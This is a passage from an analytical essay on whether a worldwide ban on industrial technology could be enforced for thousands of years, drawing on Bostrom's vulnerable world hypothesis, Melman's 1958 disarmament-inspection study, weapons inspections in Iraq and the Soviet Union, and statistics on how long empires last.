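Bostrom considers a similar question in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Suppose a new technology lets individuals cause mass destruction, and a few people would use it even at great cost to themselves. If one such person is enough to devastate civilization, persuasion only helps if it reaches all of them. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of such people would reduce the risk from such technologies by perhaps 5 or 10 percent.

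The estimate is this low because nobody knows how many such people it would take. Bostrom treats each order of magnitude (factor of ten) as about equally likely. Halving a number lowers it by about 0.3 orders of magnitude. If the number required could lie anywhere across four orders of magnitude, the chance that halving changes the outcome is 0.3 divided by 4, or about 7.5 percent.

Bostrom is more hopeful about technologies that only a few people can use. If a dangerous technique requires a special laboratory, for example, screening the staff could help a good deal. In some other cases, making even a few powerful states more peaceful could help.

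Industry is different, because no lone dissenter could rebuild it and most groups that tried would fail. Halving the number of groups that try could therefore roughly halve the chance that one succeeds in any given year.

Persuasion could achieve much more against technologies that require many willing people to find one another. Suppose an ironworks needs 200 willing people from a district of 100,000, and each person has a 0.3 percent chance of being willing. The district would have 300 willing people on average and would almost certainly have enough. If shared belief halved that chance, the average would fall to 150, and the probability of finding 200 would be less than 1 in 10,000. The same change would make practically no difference for a weapon that one person can use, because the district would still have about 150 people willing to use it.

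But this calculation assumes that willing people are scattered at random and decide independently. They would move closer together, as members of new sects often do. Ten million willing people spread evenly across the world might never build anything, but 100,000 of them in one coal-bearing valley might have an ironworks within a generation. People also change their beliefs in groups. If a preacher convinced a whole province that engines were a gift from God, the number of willing people could rise from a few hundred to a million in a few years.

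A king who no longer believed in the taboo could still hire or compel believers to dig mines and work on engines. To prevent this, the taboo would have to forbid working on engines as well as owning them, and believers would have to obey it even when hungry or threatened. Rulers and large landowners would especially need to believe, because they control the spare grain that would feed the workers.

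A widespread refusal to work could stop a steelworks, but a small furnace might need only a dozen people and a landlord willing to allow it. Rebuilders could begin with small projects and use the profits to attract more workers. Their neighbors might disapprove, but people as opposed to fighting as the Amish are could do little more than refuse to trade.

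## What would a prohibition backed by force have to do?

People who refuse to fight can shun a town that builds an engine, but the engine will keep running. Somebody else would have to go there and take it apart, and might have to fight the owner's guards first. If a ban on industry were worldwide, its enforcers would have to decide what to forbid, watch every place where someone could build it, and tell forbidden work from permitted work. They would also have to arrive in time to stop it, defeat anyone who resisted, and keep doing this for thousands of years.

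### Deciding what to forbid

An enforceable law has to name something that people can see or measure. A ban on "technology that depends on industry" would be too vague for a village constable to enforce. A ban on steam engines would be clear enough, but by the time an engine is running, its builders also have a foundry, a boring machine and trained workers, and they can build another.

The law could instead forbid people to melt iron, which would still let smiths hammer out nails and ploughshares. But it would also take useful things from people with no interest in engines, such as the cast-iron tools Chinese farmers were using more than two thousand years ago. And it wouldn't stop people from building the first engines. Iron made steam engines cheaper, but some of the earliest in England had brass cylinders, which a bell founder could cast.

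A size limit may be the easiest rule to enforce. Medieval smelters often used furnaces about as tall as a person, while an eighteenth-century charcoal blast furnace was usually at least six meters high. An inspector could check a three-meter limit with a pole.

If the law bans earlier steps toward a technology, enforcers get more warning, but more people will have an ordinary reason to break the law. Ming China had this problem when it tried to keep fishermen and merchants off the sea.

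A prohibition would have to be revised repeatedly, because no fixed list of banned technologies would stay adequate for long. In *Inspection for Disarmament*, a Columbia University study of whether inspectors could enforce a disarmament treaty, Melman (1958) warned that an inspection system designed for present weapons may be useless a few years later. He saw a strong case for letting the international authority redefine what was illegal, because a country might otherwise tie the rules to a technology that was about to become obsolete. Technology would change more slowly in a low-technology world, but people rebuilding it would not have to follow the original route. If the law banned only steam engines, for example, they could attach an electric generator to a legal watermill.

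### Inputs worth guarding

A prohibition would be easier to enforce if rebuilders needed a scarce input that others could control. Nuclear weapons have such a choke point. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) repeats what the American bomb designer Ted Taylor told the writer John McPhee, that a crude bomb would take about a dozen kilograms of plutonium oxide, some high explosive, and a few things from a hardware store. Nobody knows an easy way to make plutonium oxide, and governments control who gets it.

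Bostrom agrees that restricting materials works well against some dangers, but it fails when the ingredients are everywhere. Industry is closer to the second case, because iron ore is common, scrap would lie in every ruined city, and farmers need iron. Even the desperate governments in Bostrom's story about easily made nuclear bombs don't try to abolish metal. Enforcers would have to rely on imperfect control of several inputs.

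| Input | What makes it easy to control | How rebuilders might get around the controls |
|---|---|---|
| Mines | Deep mines stay in one place and need pumps and many workers | Use scrap, charcoal and coal near the surface |
| High-temperature furnaces | They are tall and smoky, and easy to demolish | Build many small ones, or work in a pottery or bell foundry |
| Fuel | It takes whole woods and long lines of carts | Buy it through the ordinary trade in firewood and charcoal |
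| Machine tools | Few people have a lawful use for large, accurate ones | Keep a small lathe in a barn and use it to make bigger ones |
| Books | Very little | Copy them, hide them or memorize them |

Machine tools look like the best of these, because a farming society could get by with a few licensed clockmakers and instrument makers. But people could hide tools before the ban began, and a long, accurate screw, greased and buried, could save whoever dug it up centuries of work. Melman asked three teams to devise ways of cheating his inspectors, and judged that the plan most likely to succeed was to conceal weapons while the treaty was still coming into force. He also had two colleagues test whether records of a factory's past inputs could reveal how much it had really produced, but the margin of error was probably too large for the method to be useful.

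Books are the worst choke point, and enforcing a ban on them would also spread some of the knowledge it was meant to suppress. In Bostrom's story, the physicist Leo Szilard discovers the easy bomb and wants his colleagues to stop publishing. If he doesn't tell them why, they will probably ignore him, but if he does, he spreads the discovery. Enforcers would have the same problem whenever they trained an inspector. Anyone who can recognize a half-built boring machine knows roughly what it is for, so the inspectors would be among the people best able to rebuild industry.

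Enforcers could also own a choke point instead of guarding it. The Acheson-Lilienthal report, written for the American State Department in 1946, dealt with controlling atomic energy. According to Freeman and Yaker's *Disarmament and Atomic Control* (1958), it concluded that simply outlawing the bomb would put too much strain on governments' good faith, and that continuous inspection of national plants would be impractical and offensive. It proposed that an international authority run all the dangerous work, including research, and leave governments only the "safe" activities, which used material unsuitable for bombs.

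A low-technology world could do something similar by letting a single order of ironmasters run every large furnace. Inspectors would no longer have to guess what a private furnace was for, since any private furnace above the limit would be illegal. But the ironmasters would then have the skills, fuel and furnaces that rebuilders need.

### Watching people or watching furnaces

Bostrom gives the fullest account of what it would take to watch everyone. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make it extremely likely that civilization will be devastated, unless the world changes how it governs itself. At present, states can't reliably stop small groups from breaking the law in secret, no institution can reliably settle the gravest disputes between states, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy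 civilization even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true.

He illustrates it with the easy bombs. In the optimistic version of that story, police enforce the ban on glass and batteries with raids, paid informers and executions on the spot. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with homemade nuclear weapons until society is too broken for anyone to assemble a bomb from scrap. Even that collapse would only postpone the problem, because people would still remember the secret, and it would "lie in wait" until their descendants learned to make sheet glass and generators again.

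Bostrom considers countering such dangers with preventive policing, which means monitoring people closely enough to stop a forbidden act before they complete it. In his most extreme example, everyone wears a "freedom tag", a deliberately Orwellian name for a device worn around the neck and fitted with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the recordings as they come in and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send a police unit or a drone. The system would cost about $140 per person a year, or roughly $1.1 trillion for 8 billion people, which Bostrom puts at less than 1 percent of the world's economic output.

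Bostrom calls general relinquishment "exceedingly unpromising" and discusses policing and world governance as ways to make continued technological development safe. The tags are also products of advanced industry. He worries about a person who could destroy a city alone, perhaps with a few hours' preparation, which is a very different threat from a steelworks.

Bostrom says the feasibility of preventive policing depends on how long the forbidden act takes, how observable it is, and whether police can distinguish it from behavior they want to allow. The first two factors favor a ban on industry, because rebuilding would take years or decades and much of the work would be outdoors. Enforcers could therefore leave most people alone and watch the places where someone might put a large furnace.

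Melman's estimates give some idea of how many inspectors this might take. He assumed about two for each uranium mine or mill in the United States, and 10 to 20 for each aircraft, radio or explosives factory. His total was 15,000 to 31,000 field staff, or about one for every 6,000 to 11,000 Americans at the time. In a low-technology world of 500 million people, the same ratio would mean 45,000 to 90,000 inspectors, about the size of a large pre-industrial army. They would have to search valleys on horseback where nobody was supposed to be working, without the aircraft and list of factories that Melman's staff would have had.

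Inspectors would need help from local people. Melman wanted every citizen to have a legal duty to report violations, and wanted inspectors to protect informants, if necessary by moving them abroad. To check that governments weren't intercepting reports, inspectors would constantly mail themselves test letters from all over the country. In a 1958 poll for the study, the share of people who said they would report secret weapons work in their own country ranged from 50 percent in Britain to 83 percent in Japan.

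All of this could work without electricity. If an ironworks employed 200 people, and each had an independent 1 percent chance of informing on it, there would be an 87 percent chance that at least one of them would inform. The workers' decisions might not be independent, though, especially if they all came from a village that wanted the ironworks.

### Why an ironworks is easier to find than a laboratory

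Melman was not very worried about tanks and artillery, because making them in useful numbers means moving a lot of metal. Long-range missiles were harder to police, but he estimated that an arsenal of 200 to 400 would take 40,000 to 80,000 worker-years. A cheat would have to hide many different kinds of work at once, and inspectors would need to notice only a few of them.

Biological weapons were the exception, because developing them takes much the same methods, equipment and staff as medical research. Even a laboratory test can miss a weapons site, because a dangerous strain often grows only on a special medium that the inspectors don't know about.

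The Soviet Union later showed how much a government could hide in this way. It signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, which provided for no inspectors, and then expanded its weapons program under cover of a civilian drug-making organization called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people worked on the program. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments learned how large the program was only after one of its leading scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Russia's president admitted in 1992 that the program had existed.

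Pasechnik's defection supports Melman's belief in informants, but it came about fifteen years after the program began to expand, and rebuilders could do a great deal in that time.

They could not, however, use a drug company as cover for an ironworks. A charcoal furnace making 300 tons of iron a year, a common output in eighteenth-century England, would burn about 600 tons of charcoal, which takes the annual growth of about 750 hectares of managed woodland. If a cart holds half a ton, more than three cartloads would arrive every day. Travelers would see the smoke, and neighbors would notice the rising price of firewood.

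The workshops where rebuilders made their tools would be much harder to find. Under British rule in Palestine, the Jewish underground army ran a network of secret arms workshops, some with more than a hundred workers. The British knew or suspected the workshops existed, and they searched roads, ports and private houses. By Melman's account, they found no more than 1 percent of the illegal arms made in the country or smuggled into it. The workshops mostly made small arms, grenades and mortars, which are easier to hide than a steam engine, but a lathe is no bigger than some of the machines the workshops must have used.

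### How often inspectors would have to come

How often enforcers must inspect depends on how often people try to rebuild. Suppose one group somewhere in the world makes a serious attempt each decade, and half of these attempts would succeed if nobody interfered. That is a 1 in 20 chance of a successful attempt each year. For the prohibition to have a 90 percent chance of lasting 10,000 years, the yearly chance can be no higher than about 1 in 95,000. The enforcers could therefore miss only about 1 in 4,750 of the attempts that would otherwise succeed, which means stopping about 99.98 percent of them.

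Inspectors get more than one chance to find each project. Breakout time runs from a group's first detectable step to the point where enforcers can no longer defeat it. If industry returned at its original pace, neighbors might have 40 to 70 years to destroy it, so a breakout time of 30 years allows for faster progress. Suppose each inspection has a 50 percent chance of finding an existing project. The chance that a project escapes *n* inspections is then (1/2)^*n*. This is 1 in 4,096 after 12 inspections, which is slightly too high, and 1 in 8,192 after 13, which is low enough. Thirteen inspections in 30 years means one about every 2.3 years.

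Other assumptions change the schedule as follows.

| Assumption | Inspections needed | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 13 | 2.3 years |
| One attempt a century instead of one a decade | 9 | 3.3 years |
| Each inspection finds 75 percent of projects | 7 | 4.3 years |
| Each inspection finds 20 percent of projects | 38 | 9 to 10 months |
| Breakout time of 10 years | 13 | 9 months |

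Better inspections help enforcers more than a tenfold drop in attempts to break the prohibition. Enforcers might therefore gain more from having an informant in every village than from preaching against engines, although preaching might also persuade some villagers to inform.

The calculation assumes that each inspection is an independent chance to find the project, which is probably too optimistic. Melman describes an arms workshop inside a leather tannery that smelled so bad that inspectors would not go in. A smell that keeps out one inspector will probably keep out the next twelve. Suppose that inspectors never search 1 percent of projects for reasons like this. On average, five of the 500 attempts that could succeed over 10,000 years would then go undetected, and the prohibition would have less than a 1 percent chance of lasting that long.

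To avoid this, Melman recommended teams drawn from many countries, because something that looks normal to people from one country may look odd to people from another. He also wanted to move inspectors around at random. Both would be possible in a low-technology world, but a team that had crossed an ocean by sailing ship would need interpreters and local guides, and the guides might be friends with the people being inspected.

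### Getting there in time and winning

Once an inspector found a furnace, enforcers would usually have time to reach it. An army that marches 20 kilometers a day covers 1,000 kilometers in 50 days. Even a year's journey would take up only a small part of a 30-year breakout time.

Deciding to send the army could take much longer. Bostrom points out that governments need time to explain why they should act together, answer objections and agree on terms, and that domestic opposition or a single reluctant country can delay them for decades. If assembling a force took 15 years, inspectors would have only the remaining 15 to find the project, and would have to visit every 14 months. The enforcers would do better with a small standing force and permission to use it.

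Enforcers would also gain a great deal by using force early. A few armed men can end a project in an afternoon when it consists of a dozen workers and a chimney, but once it has produced several hundred cannon, even a much larger army might fail, especially if that army had to land from the sea.

Demolition alone may not be enough. Iraq still had its scientists after Israel's 1981 air raid, and it began a larger secret program to enrich uranium. Enforcers who pulled down a furnace would also have to deal with the people who had learned to run it. They could imprison these people, hire them as inspectors, or scatter them among distant towns so that no one place had all the skills.

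For the most dangerous cases, Bostrom mentions locking up anyone who seems to have more than a 1 percent chance of attempting to destroy a city. He thinks the public might accept imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter after a few cities had been lost. Nobody could justify this as a way to stop ironworks, because enforcers can wait until a suspect has built something. Bostrom's milder alternative, keeping people under weak suspicion away from the necessary equipment and materials, suits a ban on industry much better.

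### When a government is doing the cheating

The rebuilders considered so far have been private groups, but a king is the person most likely to want cannon and steamships, and his own police won't report him. For this reason Bostrom thinks that some dangers require effective global governance as well as policing within each country. He compares a state that refuses to monitor its people to a failed state that shelters pirates, and says that other states would have grounds for complaint. Either a world government or a single dominant power could compel such a state to cooperate.

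Melman's historical cases suggest that governments are the main problem. E. J. Gumbel, a contributor to his study, concluded that large-scale illegal arms production requires the help of at least part of a government. After the First World War, Germany had to disarm under Allied inspection, but its government organized secret rearmament, partly in Russia. Germans hid weapons in hollow walls, or packed them into crates and kept them moving around the country by rail. Much of the public regarded anyone who helped the inspectors as a traitor. In Palestine, the secret army answered to a shadow government that most of the Jewish population supported. The army's former leaders knew of no proven British agent in their ranks.

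Iraq shows how much inspections depend on the inspectors' powers. Before 1991, international inspectors visited its main nuclear site, Tuwaitha, about twice a year, but they saw only what Iraq had declared. Iraq was secretly working on uranium enrichment in other buildings there and at other sites. Although the inspections were frequent, each visit had almost no chance of detecting this work.

After Iraq lost the Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere and kept severe trade sanctions in force. The inspectors soon found Iraq's uranium enrichment program, although Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots when one team photographed a convoy of equipment. Iraq still hid most of its biological weapons program until 1995, when inspectors had evidence that it had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could use. A senior official then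 defected, and Iraq handed over many more documents.

These inspections worked better than almost anyone realized. Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons program and destroyed its remaining stocks of chemical and biological weapons in the early 1990s. But it had destroyed many of these weapons in secret, so inspectors could not confirm that they were gone, and in 2003 the United States and its allies invaded to remove weapons Iraq no longer had.

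Enforcers in a low-technology world would have to expect many mistakes like this. Suppose 500 million people live in 100,000 districts, each district is inspected every 2.3 years, and one inspection in 1,000 produces a false alarm. That would produce about 43 false alarms a year, or more than 400 for every real attempt to rebuild. If enforcers sent an army each time, false alarms would cause more wars than real attempts would.

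The countries would also have to agree on this system before any of them had much to gain by refusing. In 1946 the American government offered to give up its atomic bombs once international control was working and violations carried penalties. The Soviet Union wanted to destroy the bombs first, limit inspections and keep its veto over punishment. It later accepted permanent inspection in principle, but the two sides kept arguing about the order of the steps. By 1957, Freeman and Yaker write, an eleven-year arms race, large stockpiles and mutual distrust had made plans for international ownership obsolete.

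In a world that had just lost its industry, no country would have a stockpile of engines to protect. That would be the best time to reach an agreement, if the survivors could communicate well enough to negotiate one.

### Repeating it for thousands of years

If there were one serious attempt a decade, a worldwide force of tens of thousands of inspectors would deal with about three during an inspector's thirty-year career. Most inspectors would never see one. They would spend their careers measuring chimneys and looking into tanneries, and would be easy to bribe, because a missed visit would almost never do harm. Melman warned that inflexible routines were a mortal danger to an inspectorate's effectiveness, and an inspectorate that lasted for centuries would have ample time to develop them.

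Enforcers could keep inspectors alert by testing them. They might secretly pay someone to build a forbidden furnace and see whether the next inspection team reported it, much as Melman used cheating teams and test letters. With a few hundred such tests a year, they would also learn how many forbidden projects an average inspection found. But the tests would not reveal blind spots that the enforcers shared with their inspectors.

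Somebody would also have to pay for all this. Nielsen notes that safety is often a public good, which markets supply too little of because everyone benefits whether or not they contribute. Each kingdom would want the others inspected but would rather spend its own grain on something else. Successful enforcement would add to this reluctance, because inspectors would seem less necessary if nobody had found an ironworks for fifty years.

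### Objections to policing the world

Robin Hanson responded to an early version of Bostrom's paper in a blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He had seen no data showing that small groups were becoming able to do more damage. He also worried that extreme, unlikely scenarios are a poor basis for policy, because people can invent equally extreme scenarios in which strong government is the danger. Since Bostrom says almost nothing about the drawbacks of more government, Hanson wanted people to look as hard for new drawbacks as for new benefits.

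For a ban on industry, Hanson's point about government matters more than his point about data, because nobody doubts that industry is possible. People who can search every barn for a lathe can also search it for hidden grain or a forbidden prayer book, and the order that controls all the iron could decide which kings get swords. Bostrom himself accepts that surveillance could help despots survive, and that a world government would be a single point of failure. If the wrong people took it over, no other country would be left to show that life could be better.

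Nielsen contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis with its opposite, the friendly world hypothesis, which holds that people are extremely unlikely to acquire capabilities that make the end of civilization almost inevitable, even if governments remain as weak as they are now. Anyone who believes this has little reason to accept a world police force, let alone the loss of industry. Nielsen believed something like it for most of his life, but he now takes Bostrom's hypothesis seriously too and wants a response that keeps most of the benefits of a liberal society. A permanent ban on industry would give up many of those benefits at the start.

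### Whether force is necessary, and how mild it could be

A world without industry could stay that way for some time with no police. But even at the slow end of Rodriguez's best guess for rebuilding, it would have only a 7 percent chance of staying that way for 10,000 years. A permanent lack of fuel could improve those odds without force. Where the fuel and the knowledge remain, though, and some people want to use them, force is almost certainly necessary for a good chance of preventing industry for that long. Otherwise, every ruler in every generation who could afford an ironworks would have to decide against building one.

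The force could be mild if it came early. Enforcers who found a lathe and a chimney that was too tall could take the lathe, knock down the chimney, and pay the owner for both. The Tokugawa shoguns did something similar when they paid gunsmiths whether or not they made guns. Nobody would have to die, and a community that expected fair treatment would be more willing to report its neighbors. If such reports raised the share of forbidden projects found at each inspection from 50 to 75 percent, inspectors could come every four years instead of every two.

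Mild measures would not work against a king with an army. Iraq opened its secret sites only after it lost a war, and even then under sanctions. The enforcers would need enough soldiers in reserve to defeat any single state before it had modern guns, and other states would have to believe that the enforcers would use those soldiers.

Mild enforcement would also have to be consistent. A single successful project is enough to end the low-technology state, so giving nearly every offender a small fine would protect the world better than executing half of them. Enforcers could stay mild only by acting early, which would mean punishing people for things that are harmless in themselves, such as a tall chimney or an accurate screw. People who had never seen an engine would need some reason to accept such punishments.

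## Could the enforcers do without advanced technology, and how long would they last?

Enforcers would also have to decide which tools to allow themselves. If they keep radios, rifles and railways, the world still has advanced technology, even if only the enforcers are allowed to use it. If they give these up, they have to travel and fight by the same means as the rebuilders, so they may arrive too late or lose.

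Kaczynski came close to this dilemma when he warned fellow revolutionaries not to adopt any goal besides destroying industry. He compared humanity with technology to an alcoholic with a barrel of wine who decides that one small drink can't hurt. If the revolutionaries also wanted social justice, for example, they would have to enforce it, because people would not become just by themselves. Enforcement would require central organization and control, which would depend on fast long-distance transport and communication, and on all the industry behind them. He thought the parts of modern technology were so tightly connected that anyone who kept some would end up keeping most.

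He didn't apply this argument to a ban on industry, but people wouldn't keep to a permanent ban on their own either. Kaczynski avoids the problem only because he has no plan to enforce a ban.

If he is right about central control, no enforcement could meet the last of Bostrom's four challenges, which is to uphold a halt to technology by means that don't themselves transform the human condition. The equivalent challenge in a low-technology world is to keep out advanced technology without using it, and enforcers who built a railway would fail it.

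But central organization doesn't always need fast transport. The medieval papacy collected taxes and judged appeals from Iceland to Cyprus by letters that took weeks or months to arrive. Officials who ration food in a famine have to act within days, whereas officials looking for ironworks with a breakout time of 30 years can spend a year on the road. Kaczynski's argument, though strong against a ban that requires watching everyone all the time, is much weaker against one that requires somebody to visit every valley every two years.

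### An armed elite with its own factories

The most obvious way to make the enforcers strong is to let only them keep industry. A few thousand soldiers with machine guns, radios and aircraft could defeat almost any pre-industrial army in open country and reach a suspicious furnace within a day or two.

The enforcers could not rely on stockpiles for long, because explosives, batteries and rubber deteriorate over decades. They would have to make their own. The Khmer Rouge could get weapons from China while other Cambodians dug canals by hand, but enforcers who ruled the whole world would have no outside supplier. They would need mines, steelworks, chemical plants, machine shops, and schools to train the people who ran them. That would be an industrial society, though nobody knows how small it could be.

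Someone who mainly wants to save forests might accept this arrangement anyway, but someone who objects to industry because it makes most people dependent on a few would probably find it worse than today's world.

The elite would also be best placed to bring industry back. Its factories would already be running, so it would only have to change its policy, while rebuilders elsewhere would need decades to make their first good cannon. An officer might smuggle antibiotics to a village where he had a child. A faction losing a power struggle might arm a province in return for support, and its opponents would then want bigger factories.

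Nobody outside the elite could prevent this, and armed guards who answer to nobody have a poor record. Rome's Praetorian Guard existed to protect the emperor, but guardsmen killed Caligula in AD 41 and Pertinax in 193, and after the second murder they auctioned the throne. *Power laws in the Roman Empire* cites a count in which 43 of 69 Roman emperors died violently, including suicides and deaths in battle.

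Bostrom notes that adding security staff can increase the risk that attackers will recruit at least one of them. If each member of an elite of 50,000 had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of passing something important to outsiders, there would be about five leaks a year.

Rebels might not destroy the factories either. Kaczynski accuses leftists of opposing a tool of power only while other people control it. He says the Bolsheviks opposed censorship and the secret police until they took over Russia, and then made both harsher than they had been under the tsars. Leftists are his political enemies, but they aren't the only people who would feel this temptation. Rebels who seized the elite's armory in the name of a stricter ban would have to decide whether to destroy the machine guns while their own enemies were still fighting.

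### Enforcers no stronger than the rebuilders

Enforcers could instead give up industry along with everyone else and rely on acting early. They would need only the weapons of a farming kingdom, because a group that has just built a tall furnace has nothing better. This is the only arrangement considered here that plainly leaves the world without advanced technology.

The enforcers could do without advanced technology only if they were stronger than anyone they had to fight. An army of 20,000 with pikes and muskets could close a town's ironworks, but it might lose to a kingdom's army of 50,000. The enforcers could raise a larger army, which would need a great deal of grain, or they could make better cannon. They would already hold confiscated furnaces and drawings, and prisoners who knew how to use them. They would therefore be most tempted to exempt themselves from the ban when it was in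 most danger. The Tokugawa shogunate gave in to a similar temptation when it lifted its own ban on large ships after Perry's arrival.

The enforcers could make this harder by dividing the knowledge. Inspectors who could recognize a boring machine would carry no weapons, and the soldiers would learn nothing about machines. Neither group could then rebuild industry without the other, although a general who captured a few inspectors could soon have both the weapons and the knowledge.

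Several regional forces could also share the work, each with the right to inspect the others. A force that caught its neighbor casting forbidden cannon would have good reason to report it. But forces that distrusted one another enough to inspect well might also start an arms race. A single worldwide force would have no rival to race against, but nobody could stop it if it decided to abandon the ban.

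### Machines that enforce the ban by themselves

People might also try to replace human enforcers with machines that destroy any forbidden works. Nobody on the ground would then have advanced technology. It is debatable whether such a world would count as low-technology, because the machines would be products of advanced industry even though they belonged to no society.

David Weber's "Safehold" novels, which began with *Off Armageddon Reef* in 2007, describe a world like this. Aliens who find their victims by detecting advanced technology have wiped out the rest of humanity. The leaders of a hidden colony decide that it must never industrialize. They alter the settlers' memories to make them believe God has just created them, and set up a church that limits people to wind, water and muscle power. Some of the founders try to preserve the old knowledge, and the colony's leader destroys their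 settlement with a weapon in orbit. The weapon is still there about eight hundred years later, when an android with a dead officer's memories wakes up and starts helping one kingdom industrialize.

The church in the novels goes to war with that kingdom, and when it starts to lose, it lets its armies use rifles and better cannon. The rebuilders avoid electricity in case it sets off the weapon. They build steam-powered warships instead, and the weapon doesn't fire on the ships.

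Weber needed the ban to fail for the story, so the plot is not evidence that a real one would. But anyone who designed such a system would face the same problems. A heat sensor set to react to a small furnace would also react to potteries and forest fires, while one set high enough to ignore them might miss the first steam engines. Every mistake the machine made would be permanent unless somebody could correct it or switch the machine off, and that person would have the power of the armed elite.

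The machine would also have to last. The two *Voyager* space probes, launched in 1977, were still sending data in 2025, but engineers had shut down many of their instruments to save power. A machine that worked for 10,000 years would have to replace its own parts, so it would need its own mines and factories. Its builders would not have to worry about guards, but they would have to be sure that thousands of years of repairs would never change what the machine did.

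### How long empires have lasted

Human enforcers who covered the world would in effect be an empire, so the lifespans of past empires suggest how long they might last. In 2011 the complexity scientist Samuel Arbesman analyzed 41 empires that existed between about 3000 BCE and 600 CE. According to Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution*, their lifespans roughly follow an exponential curve with a mean of 220 years. Such a curve would be expected if an empire, whatever its age, had about a 1 in 220 chance of ending each year.

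The lifespans that Discover lists average about 215 years, which is close to the estimate. Because the estimate is based on only 41 empires, it could easily be off by 30 or 40 years in either direction.

If empires last 220 years on average, the chance that one lasts 1,000 years is exp(−1,000/220), or about 1 percent. Only one of the 41 empires, Elam in what is now Iran, lasted that long. The list has separate entries for Rome, at 400 years, and the Byzantine Empire, at 350, so the mean depends partly on when historians decide one empire ended and another began.

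Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated the analysis with 168 empires from the last five thousand years. Rome and Byzantium are a single entry in this list, but each Chinese dynasty has its own. The empires lasted 298 years on average, and an exponential curve again fits their lifespans well. A statistical test showed no significant departure from the curve, but Ciliberti took the curve's mean from the same data, which makes the test too lenient.

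There is better evidence that the hazard is not constant. In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) found that a state's risk of ending rises steeply for about two centuries and then levels off. Their study covered 324 premodern states, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*. They suggest several possible causes, including environmental damage, growing inequality and institutions that enrich a few at everyone else's expense.

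This disagreement is not very important for a low-technology world, because a ban can last indefinitely only if the hazard keeps falling, and none of these studies found that states generally become safer as they age. If the hazard is constant, the chance that enforcement lasts depends on its mean lifetime as follows.

| Mean lifetime of the enforcers | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting 10,000 years |
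|---|---|---|
| 220 years (Arbesman's mean) | 1% | practically zero |
| 298 years (Ciliberti's mean) | 3% | practically zero |
| 10,000 years | 90% | 37% |
| 95,000 years | 99% | 90% |

The enforcers would therefore need a mean lifetime more than 400 times that of Arbesman's empires to have a 90 percent chance of lasting 10,000 years.

### When the ban and the empire end at different times

A ban can end long before the state that enforces it. The Ming government legalized private voyages 77 years before the dynasty fell. An empire can also lose control of part of its territory before it falls. Ciliberti measured each empire's size by counting the modern countries it covered, and found that empires lasting more than about three centuries usually shrank during the last fifth of their lives, which would be 80 years for an empire that lasted 400. If it lost a province with coal and iron early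 in that period, people there would have more than enough time to rebuild.

But a ban can also outlast the state that enforces it, because the next rulers may revive it, as the Qing dynasty did with the ban on sea trade. The outcome then depends on how long the gap between enforcers lasts. New enforcers who take over within the breakout time can still shut down whatever people have started. If the gap lasts 50 years and the breakout time is 30, any project begun in the first 20 years can escape. If people make one serious attempt a decade and half of such attempts would succeed, the chance that at least one escapes is about 64 percent. A single long gap might therefore end the ban, even if it could survive many short ones.

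Each change of ruler also puts the ban at risk. Haywood's *Here today, gone tomorrow* describes a study, done with two colleagues, of the Chinese emperors from 221 BCE to 1911. A reign was equally likely to end in any year, however long it had already lasted, and half of the reigns lasted less than about ten years. At that rate there would be about 690 successions in 10,000 years. If a single ruler who dropped the ban would end it for good, the ban would have a 90 percent chance of lasting that long only if no more than about one new ruler in 6,600 would drop it.

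The requirement is much less strict if the next ruler can repair the damage. Suppose one emperor in a hundred neglected the ban. There would be about seven such emperors in 10,000 years, and only one reign in eight would last 30 years, long enough for rebuilders to escape. Ignoring cases where two of these emperors ruled in a row, there is a 42 percent chance that none of the seven would rule that long. Slow rebuilding would protect the world from some negligent rulers, but not reliably for 10,000 years.

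### A world state without rivals

All these empires had neighbors, and many fell because a neighbor conquered them. A world state would have no neighbors, so it might last much longer than they did.

*Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* describes a computer model in which other states annex about 70 percent of the simulated farming states, and the remaining 30 percent collapse from within. If the same shares applied to Arbesman's empires, and nothing else changed, removing conquest would raise their mean lifetime from 220 years to about 730. A world state would then have a 26 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years, but only about one chance in 840,000 of lasting 10,000.

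Even this may be too optimistic. In the model, a growing population eventually produces more people who expect elite positions than there are positions, and the state breaks down. Large states are safer from invasion but don't last correspondingly longer, because all the largest ones eventually collapse this way. Simulated states that form after such a breakdown last only about 200 years. A world state would be the largest of all, and nobles without positions could not leave for another state.

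The economist Bryan Caplan is more worried that a world government could last. In a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), he asks why the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century were so short-lived. Hitler's lasted less than thirteen years and ended in military defeat. But the Soviet and Chinese regimes stayed secure while their leaders remained committed. They changed under new leaders who would not keep sacrificing lives and wealth, such as Khrushchev after Stalin and Deng Xiaoping after Mao.

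Caplan thinks these successors lost their faith mainly because they could compare their own countries with freer ones. High officials were especially likely to see for themselves that people elsewhere were richer and happier. A regime can cut itself off, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but then it learns nothing from other countries and falls behind them. Eventually a foreign power may be able to remove it at little risk.

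A world government would escape this dilemma. Its officials would have no better-run country to visit, and it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Caplan expects stagnation to help it last, because officials can follow the rule "Avoid all change" more easily than a rule against only the changes that threaten the regime. In a post on Econlib (2008), he repeats his estimate, which he admits is guesswork, of a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government will arise within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. Because that figure combines the chance that such a government arises with the chance that it lasts, it doesn't show how long he would expect one to last.

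Much of this reasoning applies to a worldwide ban on industry. The enforcers would want stagnation anyway, and there would be no industrial country to make them look bad. But they could not prevent comparisons with the past. A future official could read that nearly all children once survived, much as a Soviet official could visit a Western supermarket. If an armed elite had its own hospitals, the comparison would be even more damaging, because everyone else could see what they were missing.

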